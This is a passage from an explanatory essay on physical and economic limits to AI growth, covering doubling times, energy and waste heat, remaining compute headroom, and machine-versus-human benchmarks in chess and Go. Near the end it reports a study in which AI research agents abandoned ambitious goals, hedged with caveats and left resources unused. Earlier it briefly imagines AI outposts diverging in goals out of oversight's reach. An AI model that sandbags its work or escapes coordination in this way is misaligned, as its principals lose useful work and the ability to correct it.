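A later article in the series allows for better production methods and puts the shortest doubling time at four to eight months. But these rates apply to an economy made up mostly of heavy industry. The real economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools, so growth would be slower in the early years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for a general audience, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

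Economic growth has sped up sharply before. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by the economist Robin Hanson, puts the economy's doubling time at a quarter of a million years for foragers, about a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial societies. Moving to a yearly doubling would be a proportionally smaller jump than either of the earlier two, but two jumps are too few to establish a pattern.

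### Objections from economists and engineers

According to Binder, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Part of the disagreement over this is about whether machines will be able to do all physical work. In the usual model of growth, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* (2023) describes it, output depends on capital, labour and ideas. More machines are of limited use without more people to run them, and people can't be manufactured. If robots can replace workers, the supply of people no longer limits growth.

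Economists also point to cost disease, the tendency of services such as childcare to become more expensive as goods get cheaper. If people spend most of their income on services that only humans provide, total income may grow slowly. Binder replies that this wouldn't stop factories from making twice as much steel every year. Both claims could be true, because Binder measures growth in physical goods, while economists usually measure it in money.

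A few jobs that robots can't do would matter more. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That assumes displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs. If the remaining task is repairing chip-making machines, most of them couldn't learn it for years at least.

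Engineers also worry about shortages of particular parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The joints need precision gearboxes, and the world's entire output of some types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and might reach 5 to 10 million. This assumes that human engineers and managers are in charge. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. So production of complex machines can grow that fast when money isn't a constraint, although the United States achieved this partly by diverting workers and factories from other products.

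One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that doubling advanced chip output every year could be difficult with present technology, but still expects fast growth. According to a calculation in another comment, on *AI Industrial Takeoff* (a different version of the same article), extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Binder's tables can easily hide problems like these because they add up whole industries in dollars. A lathe and a chip-printing machine may both count as machinery, but extra lathes don't help a factory that needs chip-printing machines.

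*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that knowledge takes a lot of resources to produce and brings diminishing returns. His argument counts against the assumption that doubling times will keep shrinking until machines reproduce as fast as insects. It doesn't affect the yearly doubling, which requires no new knowledge once robots can do the work.

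A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables give good evidence that steel, concrete and machinery could multiply about once a year, but none about whether robots will be able to do the work or governments will let them.

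### How soon growth would run out of sunlight

Energy also limits growth directly. If a power plant takes a year to generate the energy used to build it, an economy that runs on such plants can't grow faster than 100% a year, compounded continuously, so it needs at least 0.7 years to double. Binder estimates that present solar technology takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, counting the whole supply chain. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a stripped-down solar system, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, that would do so in about 10 days. Its thin panels would last one year instead of 25, and some of the technology isn't yet in large-scale use. After including delays and the energy needed to build the factories, Binder finds that the system could double every 16 days.

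The laws of thermodynamics would not allow much better than this. Extracting iron or aluminium from ore takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best plants already use only about twice that. Even if every material were made with the minimum energy, the payback time would fall only from 10 days to 3. Binder thinks the robot and chip industries, which have much longer supply chains than the power industry, might take longer to double.

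Beyond the 3,000-fold increase that Forethought thinks solar power on Earth could bring, it estimates that capturing the Sun's whole output would provide about a billion times more again. Growth by doubling reaches such ceilings surprisingly quickly:

log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 doublings,

log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9 doublings.

An economy that doubled every year would hit the limit on Earth in less than 12 years and the limit set by the Sun about 30 years later. If energy use instead kept growing tenfold each century, roughly its past rate, it would reach the limit on Earth in about 350 years.

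The figure of 3,000 is generous. World energy use is around 18 terawatts (trillions of watts), and 3,000 times that is 54,000 terawatts, nearly half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Binder's design would yield 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land, or about 330 times present use. The two figures differ ninefold, which is only about three doublings. Materials might run short sooner. The design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains far more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

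### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, if the Earth absorbs S watts of sunlight and people release another W watts, its average temperature rises from T to about

T × (1 + W/S)^¼.

This simple estimate assumes the greenhouse effect doesn't change. T, the Earth's average surface temperature, is 288 kelvin (15°C), and S, the sunlight the Earth absorbs, is about 120,000 terawatts. Today's energy use of nearly 20 terawatts adds only about 0.01°C, far less than the warming from carbon dioxide. If energy use doubled six more times, to about 1,200 terawatts, waste heat would add 0.7°C. At 3,000 times present use, it would add about 30°C.

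Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, in about 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. The formula gives 94°C for 200,000 terawatts, so the temperature claim is roughly right.

How much an economy heats the planet depends heavily on its energy source. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, and power beamed down from space would also add heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. A fusion-powered economy would therefore overheat the planet several doublings before a solar-powered one ran out of sunlight.

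*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that the Earth has only a thin thermal margin, and that waste heat is strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. That is true only if efficiency stays the same, since a chip that uses half the energy per operation can do twice as many operations for the same heat. The margin is also wide compared with the heat AI produces. If AI drew 100 gigawatts, its heat would be less than a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and its power use would have to double almost 14 times to reach 1% of that sunlight.

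### The speed of light as a limit on reach

An agent could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its computers and factories into space, but communication between them would then involve long delays. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a signal between two machines on opposite sides of the Earth's orbit would take almost 17 minutes. To a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, that wait would feel like nearly four months. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so the answer to a question sent there would take at least 8.4 years to arrive.

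A single mind running such an empire would have to send out general instructions and leave each outpost to decide most things for itself, much as European governments did with distant colonies in the age of sail. The outposts would in effect be separate agents. If one started to pursue different goals, the others would not find out for years and could not respond for years more.

The speed of light also puts an end to growth by doubling. An agent that expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light can reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out. When it has reached R light years, the volume can't double again in less than

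(2^⅓ − 1) × R ≈ 0.26R years.

At 100 light years, this is 26 years, and at 10,000 light years it is 2,600. There are roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun. An economy that doubled every year would need 14 years to grow from using one star to using 15,000, but at least a century to reach the furthest of them. From then on, distance would limit its growth far more than the speed of its factories.

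Whether anyone could expand that fast is a separate question. Epoch AI describes a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that combined a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe with a method for taking planets apart. It concluded that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI also says that hardly anyone has worked out how long AI systems would take to develop such technology. Detailed studies of this kind have sometimes been right well in advance. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples from predictions that succeeded.

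Even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could not reach every galaxy. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so nothing launched today could ever reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away.

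## How much room is left above present AI systems

Effective compute measures gains from better software, better chips and more chips on a single scale. In March 2025 Forethought used that scale to estimate how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. It called the result a rough research note, published it to get feedback, and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

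### Adding up the gains

Forethought puts the room for improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude for software and 6 for chip technology. Producing more chips could add 5 using energy captured on Earth, or 14 using the Sun's whole output. The table shows the totals for different combinations.

| What improves | Sum | Total OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 |
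| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 12 + 6 + 14 | 32 |

The chip figure comes from Landauer's limit, and the production figures come from the supply of sunlight. Without Forethought's rounding, the last two totals would be 24 and 33. The choice of technology matters more than the rounding, since the total on Earth falls from 23 to 19 if chips never move beyond CMOS, where Ho and colleagues found about 2 OOMs of room.

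Forethought based the software figure on a comparison with human learning and a set of guesses, not on any law of physics. This figure makes up more than half of the total on Earth.

### Comparing a training run with a human lifetime

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, then 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) take 10^24 FLOP. Forethought compared this with 10^29 FLOP for training GPT-6, an OpenAI model that didn't exist yet. That figure assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn as much, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways of learning more efficiently than people do, for a total of 9 to 15, with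 a midpoint of 12.

The largest training run with a published estimate is much smaller. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI had to rely on xAI's often vague public statements. Taken at face value, it is 500 times the computation in a human lifetime, or 2.7 OOMs more.

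Davidson and Houlden chose a starting point between these two in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They considered the first AI that could do all the research at an AI company and assumed that training it would take 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest laboratory to manage by 2030.

The table keeps Forethought's midpoint of 7 OOMs for learning better than people do, and changes only the starting system.

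| Starting system | Gap to human learning | All software | All three, on Earth | All three, whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, assumed 10^29 FLOP | 5 | 12 | 23 | 32 |
| First AI to automate AI research, assumed 10^28 | 4 | 11 | 22 | 31 |
| Grok 4, estimated 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 29.7 |

A system that matches people after a smaller training run leaves less room for improvement because it has already made some of the possible gains. But Grok 4 did not match human experts at everything, so its methods were probably more than 2.7 orders of magnitude behind human learning. The calculation depends on how much computation the first human-level system will use, which cannot be determined from the largest run so far.

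Planned hardware could reach both assumed figures. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site could complete 10^28 FLOP in a little over two months and 10^29 FLOP in almost two years.

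The gaps in the table depend about as much on the estimate of the brain's computing speed as on the choice of starting system. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, so each gap could be up to 2 orders of magnitude larger or smaller.

### Learning better than people do

Davidson and Houlden give two reasons for placing the software limit far above the first AI that automates AI research. Such a system would probably use far more computation to learn than a person does, and human learning is itself far from the best possible. To support the second reason, they list seven ways to improve on human learning.

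| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material, all day | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| Fundamentally better learning rules | 3 to 30 |
| Sharing knowledge without using language | 3 to 10 |

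Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. They also widened the estimated gap between the first such AI and human learning from 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6. Adding the two ranges gave a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

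Some entries can be explained by a definite mechanism. A synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, while a training program can adjust every weight in a network according to the final error. The brain's learning rules also have to fit in the human genome, which holds about 10^9 bits, and evolution found them by blind trial. Evolution sometimes produces poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started.

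The first entry contributes the most and has the weakest support at its upper end. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws for language models, training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has some 10^14 synapses. If it receives one piece of data a second, it receives only 10^9 pieces in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Under the same laws, a smaller network trained on more data could match it with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation.

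Taken literally, that estimate can't be right. Putting the brain's numbers into the Chinchilla formula gives an equivalent network with about 300 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens of data. That is the size of a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and no network that small comes close to an adult human's abilities. The mistake is probably counting a second of sight, sound and movement as a single token. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow completely different scaling laws, which is why their range starts at 10, but a gain near 100,000 deserves very little weight.

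### Does evolution make the comparison unfair?

The figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Earlier forecasts of the compute needed to train a human-level AI were far higher. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* cites a median of 10^35 FLOP from a study called Bio Anchors, which is 11 orders of magnitude more than the lifetime figure.

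A lifetime of learning is still a better yardstick than evolution for estimating a ceiling. A child benefits from evolution's results without repeating the search that produced them. Those results fit in the genome's 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far less than the weights of a large language model. An AI could start from an equally good design if somebody found one. Finding it may take an enormous amount of computation, so human learning shows what is possible but not how soon anyone will achieve it.

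The comparison is also unfair to AI in one respect. A person learns a few languages and perhaps one profession, while a large model trains on text from nearly every field. Some of the model's extra computation goes into learning a breadth of knowledge that no person has.

### How much of the range is guesswork?

Davidson also posted *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on LessWrong, where one reader asked why better learning rules should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the number. Davidson agreed that the estimate was "especially ungrounded", since he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and that the range should be wider. He still thought the exercise was informative because the experts suggested several large improvements on the brain when they might have found none.

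Another reader found that the high estimates add up to 14 OOMs, not the 12 the paper originally gave. Davidson corrected the sum and tested raising the top of the range above human learning from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of ten years of AI progress in a single year rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15%.

Few past gains are comparable. The largest well-measured one that Davidson and Houlden cite is a fall of 2 OOMs in three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2. The same reader pointed out that this measures progress "downwards", which means reaching an old level of ability with less computation. Progress in that direction may be close to its limit, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token. The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs concerns progress "upwards", which means getting greater ability from the same computation, and Davidson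 knew of no data on that.

The whole sum has a weakness because it combines these two kinds of gain. The gap between AI and human learning is a downwards gain, because it is the computation an AI could save while staying at human level. Adding it to an upwards gain makes sense only if an order of magnitude of computation saved can produce as much further improvement as an order of magnitude of new hardware.

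Other readers doubted that one number can represent all of software, or worried about data. Much recent progress came from training on text that was already on the internet, and more researchers, human or artificial, won't find another source that large. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He also noted that internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical tasks, so AI systems might write much better training data.

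### Gains that depend on each other

Adding orders of magnitude also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor on any computer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small training runs Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

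Much of the difference came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind present language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites figures of about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, 28-fold at 10^17, and, by extrapolation, 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

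The estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is least reliable for software alone, because some improvements may appear only on larger computers than the ones available. If hardware grows too, the combined gain could be larger than the sum of the separate gains. Past gains are also hard to extrapolate over 12 orders of magnitude, because they came mostly from a few discoveries. The move to the Transformer made up 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain.

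### A distant limit doesn't mean fast progress

Davidson and Houlden's model shows how little the distance to a limit reveals about speed. It describes AI systems that do all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of hardware. The key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

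Here p measures how much adding researchers speeds up the work, and its central estimate is 0.3. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

Suppose there are 40 doublings to go, or 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automation would make progress eight times faster at first, so the first doubling takes 11 days. All 40 doublings take about eight months if r stays at 1.2, but 54 years if it stays at 0.6. Both values are within the range they consider plausible, 0.4 to 3.6.

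The evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. Research on image recognition suggested an r of 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 4 to allow for gains in ability and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would no longer be growing and good ideas become harder to find. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

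In the full model, r also falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and software has 12 OOMs of room to improve, progress begins to slow after 2 OOMs. The first 6 OOMs take about eight months and the next 3 about twenty months. Once software has gained 10.5 OOMs, one more doubling takes 22 years. The steady fall in r is only an assumption, but if it holds, diminishing returns would nearly halt progress well before the limit.

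Davidson and Houlden varied all these inputs and estimated a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years. They don't place much confidence in the numbers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that such a process would last for more than one order of magnitude.

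If software progress stalls early, further progress has to wait for hardware, so the remaining room could be enormous and still take a long time to use. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a case in which software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude and then slows. Training a new leading model takes about three months, but putting new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

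### Measured rates of progress

Recent rates of improvement give a rough idea of how long the remaining room would last if they held. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 9 a year for models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. For chip technology, Gundlach and colleagues use Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips, which gives a 32-fold gain in ten years. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, used here as a crude measure of how many chips the industry makes, has doubled about once a year, according to Davidson and colleagues.

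| | Room in OOMs | Rate of growth | Years to use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, low estimate | 12 | 2 times a year | 40 |
| Software, newer estimate | 12 | 9 times a year | 13 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 32 times a decade | 40 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 2 times a year | 17 |

The two software rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The faster rate also has a very wide range, and at 40 times a year the remaining room for improvement would run out in less than eight years.

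The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip technology and production together. The *International AI Safety Report* calculates that if this continued until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times more computation than today's. The leading laboratories can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* expects that they could capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up that production would require dramatic economic changes. Growth in training computation could therefore slow within a few years, even though 11 orders of magnitude of hardware improvement are still possible on Earth.

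## Where machines already exceed people, and by how much

Growth in computation doesn't show how far machines are ahead of people. How well anyone can measure that lead depends on what kind of ceiling the task has.

| Kind of task | Ceiling | Evidence of a lead over people |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Perfect play | Match results, ratings and handicaps |
| Tests with an answer key | 100% | Scores, until they approach 100% |
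| Open problems with checkable answers | Unknown | Solutions that experts had failed to find |
| Persuasion | Unknown | Changes in listeners' views or actions |
| Prediction | Set by chance and missing information | Accuracy over many questions |
| Laboratory work | Set by materials, time and biology | Success rates under the same conditions |

### What a rating gap in chess means

If one chess player's Elo rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

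1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 750 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.99 per game, since 10^(750/400) is about 75 and 75/76 is about 0.99. In a hundred games the weaker player could expect a little over one point, which might come from two or three draws and no wins.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov's rating was 2851. That was 49 years after the first complete chess program. In July 2026 Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, gave the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 3827 in a form of chess with altered starting positions. The Elo formula suggests that Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, would score one point against it in about 230 games. But CCRL (2026), the group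 of testers behind these lists, gives the same program 4103 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. At that rating, the formula suggests Carlsen would need more than 1,100 games to score one point.

Neither calculation is valid, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If a club whose members play only each other added 300 points to everyone's rating, every prediction about their games would stay the same. The programs on CCRL's lists play each other and almost never play rated humans, so their ratings are not tied to the human scale. The earlier comparison of Komodo with Carlsen has the same weakness. To link the two scales, testers would need many games between engines and top players, and few people want to play or watch a match that one side nearly always wins.

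### Playing without a rook

Handicaps avoid this problem by making the games close. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that learned by playing itself, has versions that start without some of their pieces. On 29 November 2025 they faced 19 strong players in Israel. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at blitz speed on home computers, in up to a dozen games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in the 31 games the program started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, so it performed like a human rated 2321.

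The project estimates that, at this slow pace, a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with Leela playing without a rook, and one rated about 2600 with Leela playing without a knight. By the second estimate, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 84% against Leela without a knight. The program's lead over the best human, given plenty of time to think, is therefore probably worth less than a knight. The knight estimate is rough because the event included only two games at those odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Benjamin, a grandmaster, was leading Leela 4 to 3 in a slow match at knight odds, with one game left.

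People do far worse against chess engines when they have to play quickly. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost, over 30 blitz games, against a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 to 14. The project estimates that, with a rook as the handicap, people play about 600 rating points worse at blitz than at slow speeds. An estimate of how far machines exceed people at chess therefore means little unless it includes the time limit.

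The handicap games also show that beating people and playing perfectly are different skills. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. If it starts without a queen, it rates every move as losing, so it has no basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that versions of Leela playing without a queen improved as they examined more positions per move, but only up to about 800.

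That limit applied to Leela's older search method. Beyond it, the program began to play like an ordinary engine, which is weaker at handicap chess. The paper's new method added about 150 rating points in online games against humans.

In Go, the weaker player takes a handicap by placing extra stones before the game begins. Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, lost with a two-stone handicap to the program Fine Art in January 2018. In December 2019 Lee Sedol won one two-stone game against the program HanDol and lost another. Those results put the machines of the time roughly two stones ahead of the best humans. Yet a machine that is far better than people on average can still have a weakness that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another computer program had discovered.

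### What draws reveal about the ceiling

Most chess experts believe that a game without mistakes ends in a draw, and the record of human play fits this. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five championship matches.

Correspondence chess goes further, because players have days for each move and may consult engines. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws in the 136 games of the 33rd world championship final, which ran from 2022 to 2025. The other ten games had a winner only because one player died. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that, as late as 1996, its author won a tournament with nine more wins than losses.

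A perfect opponent that won one game in 20 against these players and drew the rest would score 0.525, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 17 points. The draws therefore suggest that careful play with engines is already close to perfect play, but they don't prove it, because both sides use similar programs and could overlook the same winning moves. In a 2025 game described by The Spectator, Stockfish evaluated its position as easily winning, but Leela gave up its queen to build a position that Stockfish could not break into.

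Chess engines have continued to improve, although *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* (Howey) argues that their progress had slowed near a limit somewhere above 3,500 Elo. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports that in one set of 27,000 games against other strong programs, Stockfish won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%.

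A better chess engine can gain rating points in tests even if it would hardly ever win from the normal starting position, because testers often start games from lopsided openings. They do this because too many games would otherwise end in draws, and they play each opening twice, with the sides switched.

### What more computation buys

Small games show what happens as a machine approaches perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes programs trained to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points until the programs played perfectly, so before that point a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. Each added row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that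 trend held, perfect play on a 12 × 12 board would take about 340 times as much computation as on a 9 × 9 board.

Other games show the same steady gains. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite evidence that chess and Go programs also gained a roughly constant number of points each time computation grew by a fixed factor. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with only one player by comparing programs' results as if they had played each other. It fits them with

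Elo = a + d log₁₀ C,

where C is training computation and a and d are constants for each task.

The benefit of extra computation depends on where a system uses it. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of Connect Four and Pentago, found that with enough training, ratings levelled off at a point that depended on the size of the network, and further gains required a larger network.

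Extra thinking time also helps less as play improves. In one set of figures posted in *Doubling of time control*, a discussion among chess programmers, the first doubling of an engine's thinking time added 144 rating points and the next added 133. In the same discussion, Laskos estimated that doubling would stop helping the engine Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, where all its games against itself would be draws. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about these relationships.

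Better designs can make chess engines stronger without more computation. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela gained over 100 Elo points from a new network about the same size as its old one. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, while volunteers' computers tested thousands of possible improvements.

### Why a perfect score hides the distance

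Suppose a mathematics test has 100 questions, an expert answers 95 correctly, and two AI systems answer all 100 correctly. One system might barely manage the hardest question, while the other could solve problems that no person can. They get the same score because the test has no questions hard enough to distinguish them.

Small differences between high test scores can also represent large differences in ability. Fogelson and colleagues model a question as a long series of steps that must all be right. If the error rate falls with computation as it does in the Chinchilla scaling laws, halving it takes about 90 times as much training computation. A nine-point rise from 90% to 99% correct means cutting errors to a tenth, which by the same rule would take about three million times as much.

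The length of task a machine can finish, like the average number of tasks between failures, has no upper limit. If a task has n independent steps and the machine fails each with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing when

n ≈ 0.69/ε.

Cutting the failure rate from 1% of steps to 0.1% therefore raises n from about 69 to about 690.

The measure that matters depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours with one who wants to hand over a project for as long as possible. The first will eventually see little benefit from a better system, because the code will already be right nearly every time, while the second can keep benefiting. They also prove that on any measure with an upper limit, steadily improving systems eventually become indistinguishable, even if one has exponentially more computation than another. For example, any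 cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine makes almost no difference to someone who only wants to beat the champion.

### Problems nobody had solved

Because open problems have no answer key, they can test machines beyond what people already know. The AI-discovered algorithm for 3-SAT, for example, contradicted a 27-year-old conjecture. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If correct, it shows that solutions for a fluid driven by an outside force can break down after a finite time. Their list includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, many with proofs that software can check.

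Open problems come closest to comparing a machine with a whole field, since many specialists have had years to solve them. But it is still hard to tell from a machine's solutions how far ahead it is. Some problems stay open because they are extremely difficult, and others because few people have tried them. A company can also publish the problems its system solved without saying how many it attempted. A fair comparison would require choosing the problems beforehand and giving people and machines the same amount of time.

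Machines can also do checkable work very quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes. These examples mainly show that machines are faster. A large team of programmers might have done the same work, but it would have taken much longer or cost much more.

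### Research without an answer key

AI agents do much worse when they have to decide what counts as a good answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computers for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the results.

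The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own and then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI programs for criticism dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

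The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. But the low scores in this study were not borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models.

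The human authors also had more time, having spent months on their questions. The comparison is still informative because the agents didn't use all the resources they had. They struggled mainly to recognise when a line of research wasn't good enough and to find a better one.

### How far AI leads in persuasion

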